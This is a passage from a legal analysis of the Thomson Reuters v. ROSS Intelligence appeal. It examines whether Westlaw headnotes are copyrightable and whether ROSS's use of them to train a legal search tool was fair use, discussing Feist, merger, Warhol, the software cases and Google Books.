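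A compilation copyright would have helped Thomson Reuters little. The Court in *Feist* also said that a competitor may take facts from a compilation if it does not copy the selection and arrangement, and ROSS's memos drew on fewer than one in a thousand of Westlaw's headnotes. The stronger claim is that each headnote is a separate copyrighted work. ROSS's brief argued against that claim under the heading "A West headnote is not a copyrightable individual work".

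Bibas accepted the stronger claim by comparing an editor to a sculptor. He reasoned that an editor creates a headnote by "identifying which words matter and chiseling away the surrounding mass".

The comparison to sculpture shows how someone can create a work by taking things away, and it suits a headnote that reduces three paragraphs to a sentence. It works less well when the editor copies a single sentence unchanged. Uncut marble contains no one's expression, but an opinion consists entirely of the judge's, and the copied sentence keeps the form the judge gave it. Extracting that sentence is closer to cropping someone else's photograph, which adds much less than sculpting does.

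Judge Bibas considered the selection of words enough to make a headnote original. Judge Montgomery-Reeves reached the same result on a narrower and safer basis, relying on selection together with context and wording. A headnote that an editor has substantially rewritten is original enough under either approach.

### A headnote that repeats the judge's sentence

The hardest case for Thomson Reuters is a headnote that copies a judge's sentence word for word, or nearly so. Bibas considered even these headnotes original and wrote that they "have original value as individual works". The panel's reasons apply to them only in part, because the editor chose the point but the judge supplied the wording and any context in the sentence.

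The panel did not have to rule on headnotes that merely quote an opinion, because all 2,243 on appeal differed in wording from the opinions. In the passages TechSpot quotes, Montgomery-Reeves discussed the headnotes as a group and set no separate rule for near-verbatim ones. Her ruling is therefore strong authority for headnotes that editors have reworded, but much weaker authority for those that only quote.

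The two sides also disagreed about what a typical headnote looks like. ROSS Intelligence called the headnotes "verbatim or close-to-verbatim quotes". In a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, the Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents copyright owners, conceded that some headnotes are direct excerpts but said that many are not, and gave the 2,243 headnotes before the panel as examples. ROSS's description may fit much of Westlaw's collection, but it doesn't fit those 2,243.

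There are good reasons to doubt that a verbatim headnote is original. Its words fail the first half of the *Feist* definition because the editor copied them from the judge's opinion. Only the choice of sentence was the editor's own. The Copyright Act does protect selection, but it defines a compilation as a collection of materials and limits the copyright to what the compiler contributed. One sentence is hardly a collection, and without the judge's words there is no text left to copy. Bibas said that the choice expresses "the editor's idea" of the important point, which weakens his argument because copyright does not protect ideas.

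The argument for originality is stronger when an editor picks several quotations. An editor who takes twelve sentences from a fifty-page opinion to summarize its law has made a selection that another editor might not repeat. Such a selection resembles an anthology and supports a copyright in the set of headnotes for that opinion. It does not follow that the editor's employer has a separate copyright in each quoted sentence.

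Many headnotes will fall between a full rewrite and a verbatim quotation. An editor may drop a clause, join two sentences or replace a pronoun with a name. Deciding whether such changes are more than a trivial variation requires comparing each headnote with the opinion it is drawn from.

The problem has had little practical effect so far, because Bibas excluded verbatim headnotes from his ruling on copying. Thomson Reuters could still pursue some of them at trial with other evidence, such as LegalEase's instructions to work from headnotes. If the drafters used only the judge's words, Thomson Reuters would then have to explain what they took that belonged to Westlaw.

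### Whether accuracy leaves room for creativity

ROSS argued that Westlaw's editors have nothing creative to do, because the first rule for writing headnotes "forbids exercising any independent thought or judgment" and editors rarely depart from judicial language. The guideline that the panel quoted is less strict, since editors "generally" follow the court's language but must also write a headnote that makes sense by itself. Editors therefore have to decide when the second instruction should prevail.

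Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), a group of six commercial and non-profit services, argued more broadly in a brief supporting ROSS that a headnote is "almost completely unoriginal" by definition, because it exists to describe one point of law faithfully, concisely and accurately. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) summarizes the brief, which a clinic at Stanford filed.

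The best authority for this view is *Matthew Bender v. West Publishing* (1998), in which the Second Circuit held that West had no copyright in the small additions it makes to opinions, such as parallel citations and details about the lawyers. The court observed that when an editor's main aim is to be faithful to a public text, "the creative is the enemy of the true". ROSS cited the decision throughout its brief. However, HyperLaw, the publisher that wanted to copy the opinions, planned to remove West's headnotes first, so the court did not rule on them. The court also said that an editor who aims for accuracy may still exercise creativity.

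Two decisions about copies of paintings, both cited by the Copyright Alliance, help show when a copy is original enough for copyright. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), the Second Circuit protected engravings of Old Master paintings. The engravers were trying to reproduce the paintings, but they had to decide how deeply and in what shapes to cut the metal, and no two engravers would have produced identical plates. In *Bridgeman Art Library v. Corel* (1999), a federal trial court in New York refused to protect photographs of public-domain paintings. The photographers had sought exact copies, and their technical skill did not make the results original.

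The engravers and photographers all wanted accurate copies. Engraving required choices that were visible in the result, while the photographers' method was meant to avoid showing any. A headnote that condenses a page of reasoning is more like an engraving, and a verbatim headnote is more like a photograph. The accuracy objection is therefore strong against some headnotes, but it doesn't show that all headnotes are unoriginal.

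### Short phrases and part numbers

The Copyright Office does not register words and short phrases such as names, titles and slogans. ROSS drew attention to length in its first question on appeal, which asked about a "short quote or paraphrase", as listed by ChatGPT Is Eating the World. ROSS's brief also cited *Southco v. Kanebridge* (2004), a decision of the full Third Circuit that the panel had to follow.

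Southco made fasteners and gave each one a nine-digit part number. The digits stood for features such as thread size and material, so anyone who knew the system could work out a part's number from its features. Kanebridge sold a competitor's fasteners and used Southco's numbers in charts that showed customers which products were equivalent. Samuel Alito, then a Third Circuit judge, wrote that the numbers were not original because assigning one under the system required no creativity, even if designing the system did. He also compared the numbers to short phrases and titles, which copyright does not protect.

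The guidelines do not determine the text of a headnote the way the numbering system in *Southco* determined a part number. Someone who has the opinion and the guidelines still has to write the headnote, and there is no single correct text. If the guidelines did determine the text that way, *Southco* would defeat Thomson Reuters.

*Southco* is harder to reconcile with part of Bibas's ruling on the Key Number System. ROSS had alleged that a "rote computer program" made most of the decisions about organization, and Bibas replied that this would not settle the matter, because originality does not depend on hard work. That is a good answer to the objection that the work was easy, but *Southco* raises a different objection, that mechanical decisions aren't creative. Thomson Reuters could respond that people chose the topics and the program only filed things under them.

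A headnote's originality depends less on its length than on the choices that went into it. A headnote of 800 characters can contain several sentences, though many are much shorter. Bibas invented an 18-word example that does little more than trim a 37-word Supreme Court sentence and change a few words. He wrote it to illustrate copying, and it is not a very persuasive example of creativity. Still, some poems are even shorter and plainly original. Courts refuse to protect short phrases mainly because a few words seldom leave room for creativity. A short statement of a legal rule also raises the separate question of merger, since there may be few ways to word it.

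### Whether anyone can own the law

ROSS's broadest objection was that headnotes cannot be copyrighted because "no one can own the law". The phrase comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), but the principle goes back at least to *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), where the Court said that no reporter could have a copyright in its opinions.

*Banks v. Manchester* (1888) extended the principle to state courts. Ohio had given the firm Banks & Brothers the exclusive right to publish its supreme court's decisions, and the firm sued a rival that printed some of them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Banks, reasoning that judges receive a public salary and don't own the work they do as judges, and that everyone must be free to publish the law that binds them. It also denied copyright in the headnotes, because Ohio's judges had written those too.

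A month later, in *Callaghan v. Myers*, the Court considered headnotes by someone who was not a judge. The official reporter of the Illinois Supreme Court had written headnotes and other explanatory material for his published volumes. The Court held that copyright protected his contributions but not the opinions. ROSS Intelligence acknowledged in its brief that *Callaghan* allows copyright in a reporter's explanatory material.

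The Court decided *Public.Resource.Org* based on who the legal author was, although the case at first looks more helpful to ROSS because it concerned annotations to Georgia's statutes that included summaries of court decisions. A division of the legal publisher LexisNexis drafted the annotations under an agreement with a state commission, and Georgia claimed the copyright. The Court held, five to four, that anyone could copy them because the commission was their legal author and was acting as an arm of the legislature. Legislators, like judges, cannot own what they write in their official role. The Court distinguished *Callaghan* because a court reporter has no power to make or interpret law.

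Westlaw's editors have no such power either, and they work for a private company. The American National Standards Institute (2025), which coordinates the writing of private technical standards, argued in support of Thomson Reuters that the rule in *Banks* does not apply to privately written works. It has a strong interest in that position, since governments often adopt such standards into law, but it is right about headnotes. Under these cases, whether copyright can protect a text depends on who wrote it, and a private editor's summary of the law can be protected.

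Thomson Reuters claimed somewhat more from the same cases. Its brief said that the Supreme Court had upheld copyright in headnotes "as recently as 2020", according to Briefly. In 2020 the Court described *Callaghan* with approval, but the only annotations before it were Georgia's, and it denied them copyright. The Court decided *Callaghan* a century before *Feist* and did not ask whether any particular headnote was creative. These decisions show that a headnote can be copyrighted, but a court still has to decide whether a particular headnote is original.

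The Copyright Alliance also relied on *West Publishing v. Mead Data Central* (1986), in which the Eighth Circuit sided with West against the owner of Lexis, Westlaw's main rival. The case is weak support because it was about whether Lexis could show the page numbers of West's printed volumes, and the court discussed headnotes only as part of the work West puts into arranging its reports. It also predates *Feist*, and the Second Circuit rejected its reasoning about page numbers in 1998.

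Copyright in the headnotes does not stop anyone from copying the opinions, or a competitor from stating the same rules in headnotes of its own. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content* reports that Thomson Reuters told the court the case was not about who owns the law. That is a fair description of a dispute over headnotes that editors had reworded, but it would be less convincing for a verbatim headnote, which contains only the law in the judge's own words.

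## Whether a point of law can be worded in only a few ways

A competitor's freedom to write its own headnotes is of little use if a rule has only one good wording and Westlaw already owns it. Under copyright law's merger doctrine, when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, the wording merges with the idea and nobody can own it.

Even when an author has contributed enough to make a sentence original, the merger doctrine can deny it protection if too few ways to express the idea would be left for everyone else. The First Circuit reached that result in *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), a dispute over the rules of a sweepstakes that people entered with their Social Security numbers. Procter & Gamble had used an entry instruction almost identical to Morrissey's. The court accepted that there was more than one way to write the instruction, so it did not reject the claim for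 lack of originality. It denied protection because the subject was so narrow that someone who copyrighted a handful of versions could have kept everyone else from using the idea.

A headnote can also be a short, practical sentence on a narrow subject, so merger was a more promising objection for ROSS than its claim that Westlaw's editors do nothing creative.

### The banana costume case

The panel had to follow the Third Circuit's own test for merger. Hardiman (2019) applied it to a full-body banana costume in *Silvertop Associates Inc. v. Kangaroo Manufacturing Inc*. Silvertop, which traded as Rasta Imposta, had sold thousands of the costumes to a reseller. After they stopped doing business together, Silvertop found that Kangaroo, another company founded by the reseller's founder, was selling a costume much like its own. Kangaroo conceded the similarity but argued that Silvertop had no valid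 copyright.

Hardiman called merger a "rare occurrence" that courts find only when there are "no or few other ways of expressing a particular idea". There is no merger if competitors still have other ways to express the idea "as a practical matter". He acknowledged that merger is most likely with things found in nature or everyday life, such as bananas. Rasta still won, because it presented more than 20 other banana costumes that it agreed would not infringe. They differed from its own in several ways, including shape, curvature, colour and length.

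Kangaroo also relied on a related rule about scènes à faire, the stock elements that come with a subject, such as Hardiman's example of a foot chase in police fiction. He rejected this argument too. A banana costume will probably be yellow, but it could be any shade of yellow, or green or brown, and its tips need not look like Rasta's black ones.

Both rules prevent an author from monopolizing an idea, but merger removes more protection. A court ignores stock elements when it compares two works, and the rest of the work stays protected, whereas merger leaves the whole expression of the idea unprotected. In a headnote, "as a matter of law" is a stock phrase that anyone may use, even if copyright protects the sentence around it.

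Bibas rejected both defences briefly in 2025. On merger, he wrote only that "there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions". On stock elements, he said that nothing about an opinion requires anyone to reduce it to Thomson Reuters's headnotes. That is true but doesn't settle the matter. Hardiman considered which features a person making a banana costume would need, even though nobody has to make one. Similarly, someone summarizing a ruling on a familiar legal standard will need certain phrases.

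On appeal, ROSS Intelligence similarly argued that "industry conventions or other external factors", mainly the law itself, dictate any changes editors make to a judge's wording. Thomson Reuters replied that ROSS had offered no evidence of any industry convention. The manuals ROSS cited were Westlaw's own training documents, and they showed that editors could write different headnotes for the same passage.

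### The argument that the panel got merger wrong

Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit for authors who want their work to be widely accessible, filed a brief supporting ROSS. On October 2, 2026, three days after the ruling, it published Dave Hansen's response, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), subtitled "The Court Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use". A picture caption in the post says the judges got the doctrine "spectacularly wrong".

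Other supporters of ROSS had raised merger before the ruling. The brief from Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms has a section arguing that the doctrine rules out copyright in individual headnotes. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, also reported that briefs on ROSS's side relied on it. ROSS itself put the argument to the panel in roughly these steps:

1. A headnote is useful only if it states the law accurately.
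2. The court has already stated the law, so an editor who wants to be faithful to it can make only routine changes.
3. For any given holding, there are therefore few accurate wordings. It doesn't matter that language allows endless variation, because merger depends on the practical alternatives for a work with that function.
4. Copyright in one of those wordings would give West an effective monopoly over the law it states.

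ROSS added that Bibas had not given a single example of an alternative wording.

ROSS is right that only practical alternatives count, and *Silvertop* supports that. But the case ROSS cited for the point, *Educational Testing Services v. Katzman* (1986), went against the copier. A test-preparation company had used questions from standardized tests, and the Third Circuit found no merger because other people could write different questions to test the same knowledge. A particular question about punctuation can be protected even though nobody owns the rules of punctuation. A headnote relates to a rule of law in much the same way, except that a test writer can invent new material for each question, while a headnote editor has to stick to the case.

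Thomson Reuters's best reply was that editors can word a headnote differently by adding different context or including different concepts. ROSS's own expert had admitted that the number and content of headnotes can vary, and gave Lexis's headnotes as an example. Lexis's headnotes for the same opinions would be the closest equivalent to Rasta's 20 costumes.

Thomson Reuters also argued that it would have no monopoly because anyone may copy an opinion or describe the law independently. This is a weaker answer to merger, because independent authors are always free to write what they like. They were in *Morrissey*, and the court still refused protection. A lawyer who subscribes to Westlaw and writes nearly the same sentence as a headnote may also find it hard to prove that they wrote it independently.

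The panel held the headnotes copyrightable, so it necessarily rejected merger as a bar to protecting them. Montgomery-Reeves quoted the requirement that a headnote make sense without the opinion. That requirement helps justify rejecting merger, but how much depends on how much context a particular point of law needs.

### Rewording a settled rule

One way to test the two positions is to write out the alternatives. The standard for summary judgment is about as settled as a legal rule can be. Here are four accurate sentences about it:

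- A court should grant summary judgment if there is no genuine dispute of material fact and the movant is entitled to judgment as a matter of law.
- To obtain summary judgment, a party must show the absence of any genuine dispute of material fact and its entitlement to judgment as a matter of law.
- Summary judgment is improper where a genuine dispute of material fact remains.
- A judge may decide a claim without trial only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side on a fact that could affect the outcome.

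The first two differ only in grammar. The third leaves out half the rule and reverses the rest, but keeps the same key phrase. Only the fourth has substantially different wording. It would make the worst headnote because it replaces the terms that lawyers recognize and search for. It also leaves out the requirement that the law favour the winning party.

ROSS has the stronger argument on this example. The rule could be worded in a few more ways, but most would rearrange the same three phrases. More colourful wording is possible, as ROSS's brief shows by quoting a judge who called summary judgment "a lethal weapon", but an editor whose job is to state the rule clearly would have little reason to invent a metaphor.

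The concern in *Morrissey* also applies here. Courts often recite this standard, and Westlaw may have a headnote for many of those recitations. If each headnote were separately protected, West could own most of the usable short versions of the standard, even though no single headnote covers all of them.

However, merger may make little difference to such a headnote. The first version follows the federal procedural rule almost word for word, so West couldn't claim copyright in its wording anyway. Merger matters more when an editor has made small changes that might be just enough for originality.

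### Rewording a holding that depends on facts

Now suppose that a shopper slips on melted ice cream in a supermarket. The ice cream had been on the floor for 40 minutes, and two employees had walked past it. The court rules that a jury could find that the store should have known about the spill. An editor could write any of these:

- A jury may infer that a supermarket should have known of a spill that lay in an aisle for 40 minutes.
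- A store can be liable for a customer's fall if its employees passed the hazard and did nothing.
- A customer who slips need not prove that the store actually knew about the spill.
- Whether a store had enough time to discover melted ice cream on its floor is a question for the jury.

All four differ in more than trivial wording. The editor has to decide whether to mention the 40 minutes, the employees or the ice cream, and whether to write about supermarkets or stores in general. Another fact in the case would create more choices. A competitor could summarize the ruling in many ways without using Westlaw's sentence.

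ROSS could object that these sentences state four different points of law. A lawyer whose client cleaned up a spill after 20 minutes would care whether the case was about the passage of time or the inattentive employees. If the idea is the exact point in the first sentence, there are again only a few ways to word it. The test's result therefore depends on how broadly a court defines the idea.

The Second Circuit dealt with this problem in *Kregos v. Associated Press* (1991), which Thomson Reuters cited. Kregos had designed a newspaper form that used nine statistics to compare baseball pitchers. The court reasoned that if it defined the idea as the usefulness of those nine statistics, every selection of facts would merge with its idea, and copyright could never protect a selection. It defined the idea more broadly and found no merger.

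Choosing facts for a headnote is harder to separate from the idea than choosing statistics for a form, because the choice can change the legal rule that the headnote states. Still, the broader definition of the idea suits this case better, because an editor and a competitor summarizing the same passage both have to decide what to say about it. A competitor that wants to state the narrower proposition can still do so in its own words, and the more closely the proposition dictates West's wording, the weaker West's claim to that wording becomes.

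A real headnote in Thomson Reuters's brief, on the difference between a "cause of action" and a "right of action" in Virginia law, falls between the two invented examples. One part, that a cause of action accrues "when that person first comes to a right to bring action", follows the opinion almost exactly. The headnote then defines a cause of action as an act or omission that violates a duty and contrasts it with the right to sue. According to Thomson Reuters, the editor drew on different portions of a complex passage to produce a single principle. There may be few good ways to word each part, but an editor could have combined the parts differently or left one out. Thomson Reuters therefore has a plausible claim to the combination, but almost none to the part that follows the court.

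### Merger and the 2,243 headnotes

Bibas left out headnotes that closely tracked the opinion. This probably removed many of the best candidates for merger, because an editor will usually repeat what the court said when a settled rule can be worded in only a few ways.

For many of the headnotes that remained, the opinion supplies another wording, which anyone may copy. When the judge spread the point over a page and never stated it in a sentence, the editor had to condense it, and there are usually several ways to do that, as in the supermarket example. It is therefore hard to argue that merger defeats the copyright claims in the whole group.

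Some headnotes may still be vulnerable to the merger argument. An editor might have taken a standard legal test and changed a few small words, as in the example Bibas invented from *Feist*. Such changes can reveal copying without showing that there were many other good ways to state the test. The public cannot count how many headnotes are like this because they are under seal, and Bibas addresses merger for all the headnotes in one sentence.

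ROSS's strategy made such a broad answer more likely. It argued that no headnote is copyrightable, and Thomson Reuters criticized it for seeking a categorical rule. Such a rule fails if a substantial share of headnotes have real alternative wordings. ROSS might have shortened the list, and perhaps reduced the damages, by arguing to exclude particular headnotes, but it would still have been liable for the rest unless its use was fair.

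A middle position is that a headnote has "thin" protection, which covers only very close copying. Anna Chauvet, a partner at the law firm Finnegan, suggested before the ruling that the court might take this position because "[t]here are only so many ways to explain a legal doctrine accurately". She thought that works such as the bulk memos might then be allowed to resemble the headnotes closely. In *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), the glass jellyfish case that ROSS cited for its definition of merger, the Ninth Circuit also left the artist a thin copyright against nearly identical copies.

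Thin protection would suit a lightly reworded legal rule better than either full protection or none. ROSS would probably still have lost, because Bibas had already applied a similar standard.

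## Whether training served a different purpose from Westlaw's

After the panel upheld copyright in the headnotes, ROSS could win only on fair use. The first factor, the purpose and character of the use, seemed to favor ROSS because lawyers read headnotes on Westlaw, while ROSS used them to train a program and never showed them to anyone. Thomson Reuters replied that both companies used headnotes to help lawyers find the law. Both descriptions of ROSS's use are accurate, so the result depended on which one the court compared with Westlaw's purpose.

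### From *Campbell* to *Warhol*

Pierre Leval, then a federal trial judge in New York, proposed transformative use in a 1990 article. The Supreme Court adopted the idea four years later in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Court asked whether a new work merely takes the place of the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". It also refused to presume that commercial uses are unfair, since news reporting, criticism and similar activities are usually done for profit. The more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature counts against it.

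*Campbell* also concerned the copier's reason for choosing a particular work. A parodist has to imitate a song to make fun of it. A satirist who borrows the same song to mock something else could have used another tune or written one, and so needs some other justification. The Court said the claim to fairness weakens when someone copies to "avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh".

Some lower courts later treated almost any new meaning or style as transformative. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984, *Vanity Fair* had paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that Warhol could use her portrait of Prince as the reference for one illustration. Warhol made the illustration and 15 more pictures. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of the other pictures to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000 for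 the cover of a commemorative magazine, and Goldsmith received nothing. The Court considered only that licence. Goldsmith also licensed photographs of Prince to magazines, so the two uses had substantially the same purpose, even if Warhol's picture conveyed something different about Prince.

After *Warhol*, a court applying the first factor has to do roughly the following:

1. Identify the particular use that the owner complains about. The same copy may be fair in one setting and unfair in another.
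2. Decide how far the purpose and character of that use differ from the original's. This is a matter of degree.
3. Weigh the difference against any commercial purpose. A small difference may not be enough for a business.
4. Consider whether the copier had some other justification for using this work.

Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans illustrate the last step. Campbell's designed its label to sell soup, but Warhol copied it to comment on consumer goods, which he could hardly have done without a label people knew.

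ROSS conceded that its use was commercial. Bibas added, quoting an earlier Supreme Court decision, that the company stood to profit "without paying the customary price". Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, so there was no price it could have paid, but its use was still commercial. A university that trained a ranking program on headnotes only to study legal language would have had a stronger argument at the third step.

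### Two accurate descriptions of the same use

In its opening brief, ROSS called its use "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). In its earlier petition, ROSS said it had applied "advanced mathematical and statistical algorithms" to the headnotes. On this account, lawyers read headnotes to learn what a court decided, while ROSS wanted only the statistical patterns in the headnotes' wording.

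Thomson Reuters described the purposes as identical. According to Stevens & Lee, it argued that ROSS was also helping researchers find relevant law and marketed its product as a cheaper direct replacement. Practice Source quotes the company's brief as accepting that there "may be factual circumstances" in which this kind of copying is fair, but not when the aim is to create a commercial substitute for the original.

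The comparison with Westlaw changes as the description becomes broader:

| What ROSS was doing | What Thomson Reuters does with headnotes | How alike the purposes are |
|---|---|---|
| Turning legal language into numbers | Giving lawyers short statements of law to read | Hardly alike |
| Teaching a program which passages answer a question | Training its own search function | Very alike |
| Helping lawyers find relevant law | Helping lawyers find relevant law | The same |

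The middle row depends on a fact that was less clear in 2025. Bibas noted then that the parties disputed whether Thomson Reuters used headnotes to improve its internal search tool. In the panel's opinion, Montgomery-Reeves stated that the company had used them to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search function in Westlaw. So even under ROSS's narrower description, its use partly overlaps with what Thomson Reuters was already doing. This overlap can't decide the matter alone. Westlaw's editors wrote headnotes mainly for people to read, and if an owner's own training were enough, any publisher could defeat a fair-use defence by training a model before its competitor did.

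The Supreme Court has supported both levels of description. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), it accepted that Google had copied Java's interface code partly for the same reason Java's creator, Sun Microsystems, had written it, to let programmers call up ready-made functions. But nearly any use of a program shares its purpose at that level, so the Court looked at the purposes "more specifically described". In *Warhol*, it set aside the artistic differences between the two portraits and compared how a magazine would use them. Neither decision contains a rule for choosing how specific to be.

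The panel judged ROSS's use mainly by the purpose of its legal-research platform. TechSpot quotes Montgomery-Reeves as saying that the intermediate step of training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". She gave this difference little weight because ROSS had trained the program "for the benefit of its legal-research platform". The platform helped researchers find law, as Westlaw's headnotes do, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), a commentary on AI governance and the ruling, Markus Brinsa concludes that the panel did not think training gave ROSS a new purpose.

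This should not have surprised anyone who heard the argument in June. *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a note on the hearing by the law firm Sterne Kessler, described "meaningful skepticism" that a system with the same end function as the original could qualify as fair use.

Under the panel's approach, training could still count in a copier's favour in some cases, because the panel treated training as a means and looked at the purpose it served. For example, a company that trained a program on headnotes to detect forged court documents would take the same intermediate step as ROSS, but for a purpose much less similar to Westlaw's.

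In a footnote, the panel also considered ROSS's good faith. Brinsa reports that the panel described ROSS's attempts to enter Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in it, even after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. An employee had also used a student account while hiding whom he worked for. The panel said this conduct counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters. That qualification was sensible because the Supreme Court had doubted in *Google* whether bad faith has any role in fair use.

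### Why courts excused copying in the software cases

ROSS's best precedents were the software cases on intermediate copying.

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence, which would have required Accolade to let Sega manufacture the games. It bought a console and three game cartridges, and used a decompiler to translate the machine code on the cartridges into code its engineers could read. They compared the results to find out what a game had to do to run on the console. They then wrote a manual that described those requirements without including Sega's code, and Accolade's programmers used it to make their own games.

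Copyright does not cover functional methods, so the requirements were unprotected, but people can't ordinarily read them from machine code. The Ninth Circuit held that disassembling the code was fair use because it was the only way to reach the unprotected elements and Accolade had a legitimate reason to seek them. Otherwise, Sega could have used the copyright in its code to control ideas that copyright does not protect.

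*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) was closer to the dispute between ROSS and Thomson Reuters, because the finished product competed directly with the original. Connectix's engineers repeatedly copied the basic operating code inside Sony's PlayStation console and watched how it behaved, so that they could write a program for playing PlayStation games on a Macintosh. The finished program contained none of Sony's code. The Ninth Circuit called it "modestly transformative" because it let people play the games in new places, even though it did much the same job as the console.

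Sony had argued that Connectix could have made fewer copies by using another engineering method. The court declined to supervise engineering choices that closely. It found it sufficient that Connectix needed to copy the code to study it, whether or not it needed every copy.

*Google v. Oracle* belongs in this group only loosely, since the copied code appeared in Google's Android software. Google copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code, the labels programmers use to call functions in Java, and wrote its own code to carry out those functions. The Court found the copying transformative because Google used the labels to create a new smartphone platform where programmers could apply skills they already had.

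Google had less need to copy than Accolade did. As Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in dissent, Apple and Microsoft had built mobile systems with their own declaring code. Google could have done the same, but programmers would then have had to learn new labels. ROSS can use Thomas's point to argue that the Supreme Court does not require strict necessity.

### Why the courts treated headnotes differently

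Bibas had declined to apply the software cases in 2025 because they concerned computer code and because ROSS, unlike the copiers in those cases, had no need to copy.

The point about code is the weaker one. Programs raise special problems, but courts have also excused the wholesale copying of prose when a machine processed the text for a different purpose, as the Second Circuit did with millions of books in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). In his commentary on the trial judge's ruling, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), law professor Matthew Sag found the judge's handling of the reverse-engineering cases "a bit suspect".

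The point about necessity is much stronger. Accolade couldn't see what it was entitled to use until it had copied Sega's program, whereas ROSS already had about ten million opinions in ordinary English that nobody owned. Brinsa reports that the panel distinguished the software cases on this ground, and quotes its answer to ROSS: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

Ease was the drafters' own explanation. The panel's opinion quotes evidence that headnotes gave them "an easy way" to frame questions.

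LegalEase could have made the memos without Westlaw's headnotes. A drafter would open an opinion, look for a passage that settles a legal point, and write the question it answers. If a judge wrote that a landlord must give thirty days' notice, the question would be how much notice a landlord must give. The drafter would then look for weaker passages and grade all of them, which the project required anyway. ROSS could also have started from free summaries for some opinions. The Supreme Court's reporter of decisions, for example, publishes a syllabus with most of the Court's rulings, and copyright does not cover the official work of federal employees.

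Such memos would have cost more than $40 each if drafters had to read more of each opinion. The extra money would have paid for the work of deciding what an opinion establishes and stating it briefly, which Westlaw's editors had already done. That work closely resembles the drudgery that the Court mentioned in *Campbell*. Bibas thought ROSS could have created everything in Thomson Reuters's material itself or paid LegalEase to create it lawfully, and ROSS's lawyer conceded at argument that the questions could have come from the opinions.

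ROSS's strongest reply on necessity comes from *Google*, because Google also had an alternative to copying. But the Court excused Google because programmers had spent years learning Java's labels, and a new platform without them would have wasted that effort. Lawyers didn't need to know Westlaw's headnotes to use ROSS, which offered a way to search without learning a special system.

*Connectix* doesn't support ROSS's argument either. The Ninth Circuit refused to choose among engineering methods that would all have involved copying Sony's code, whereas ROSS had an alternative that involved no copying from Westlaw.

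Bibas took his standard from *Warhol*, which asks whether copying is "reasonably necessary to achieve the user's new purpose". This is less demanding than absolute necessity, so a company might meet it if the alternative to copying were ruinously expensive or produced a much worse program. ROSS had the burden of proof, so it would have needed evidence of something like that. Showing that the copied material was a convenient source of questions is far from enough.

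### The search tool in *Authors Guild v. Google*

Google scanned more than 20 million books, many of them still in copyright, without asking their authors. It kept complete digital copies so users could search the text. A search for a phrase listed the books that contained it, usually with up to three snippets, each about an eighth of a page. Google blocked parts of every book so nobody could assemble a whole text from repeated searches, and it showed no snippets from works such as dictionaries, where a few lines may be all a reader wants.

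Leval, by then a judge on the Second Circuit, wrote the opinion upholding this as fair use. Google's profit motive did not change his view that its purpose was "highly transformative". Authors write books for people to read, whereas Google copied them to tell people which books used certain words, and how often. The snippets gave people just enough context to judge whether a book was worth finding.

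*Google Books* appears to be a very good precedent for ROSS. Both companies copied text to build a commercial search engine, and ROSS, unlike Google, showed its users none of the disputed text. Sag found it "puzzling" that Bibas had denied transformative use while acknowledging that ROSS's results contained no headnotes, and criticized him for failing to consider *Google Books* under the first factor. Sag also named two other cases that Bibas had omitted. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit approved a searchable library of scanned books, and in *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the Fourth Circuit allowed the company behind Turnitin to store students' essays to detect plagiarism.

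The panel did consider Google Books. According to Brinsa, it reasoned that Google's tool served a different purpose from reading and could even lead people to buy the books, whereas ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw and did not send users to it. The effect on Westlaw's customers belongs mainly to the fourth factor, but the distinction based on purpose holds without it.

Unlike ROSS, Google and Turnitin also needed to copy the particular works they used, which brings their cases into line with *Campbell*. Google could not have told anyone which books contained a phrase without copying those books, and Turnitin has to store an essay to find out whether a later student has copied it. ROSS's engine searched opinions and gave users no information about headnotes. The headnotes were raw material that other questions about the law could have replaced. In this respect, ROSS was closer to a satirist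 who borrows a convenient tune than to a parodist who needs that particular one.

### The Third Circuit's decision on building codes

ROSS had a more recent precedent from the Third Circuit itself. In *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes* (2026), a standards organization sued a company for posting online the organization's technical standards, which governments had incorporated into building law. The organization asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have made UpCodes take the standards down while the case continued. The trial court refused because it thought UpCodes would probably succeed on fair use, and the Third Circuit affirmed, according to Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in*.

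According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*, the trial court had found the use transformative because UpCodes published the standards to give the public access to the law. The court found this even though UpCodes is a for-profit company and its use was partly commercial. It also accepted that UpCodes needed to copy whole standards, because the law had incorporated them whole.

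The decision helped ROSS because it showed that a business could copy for profit and still have a good fair-use defence, and because it treated public access to law as a distinct purpose. Davies therefore opened his argument with the case.

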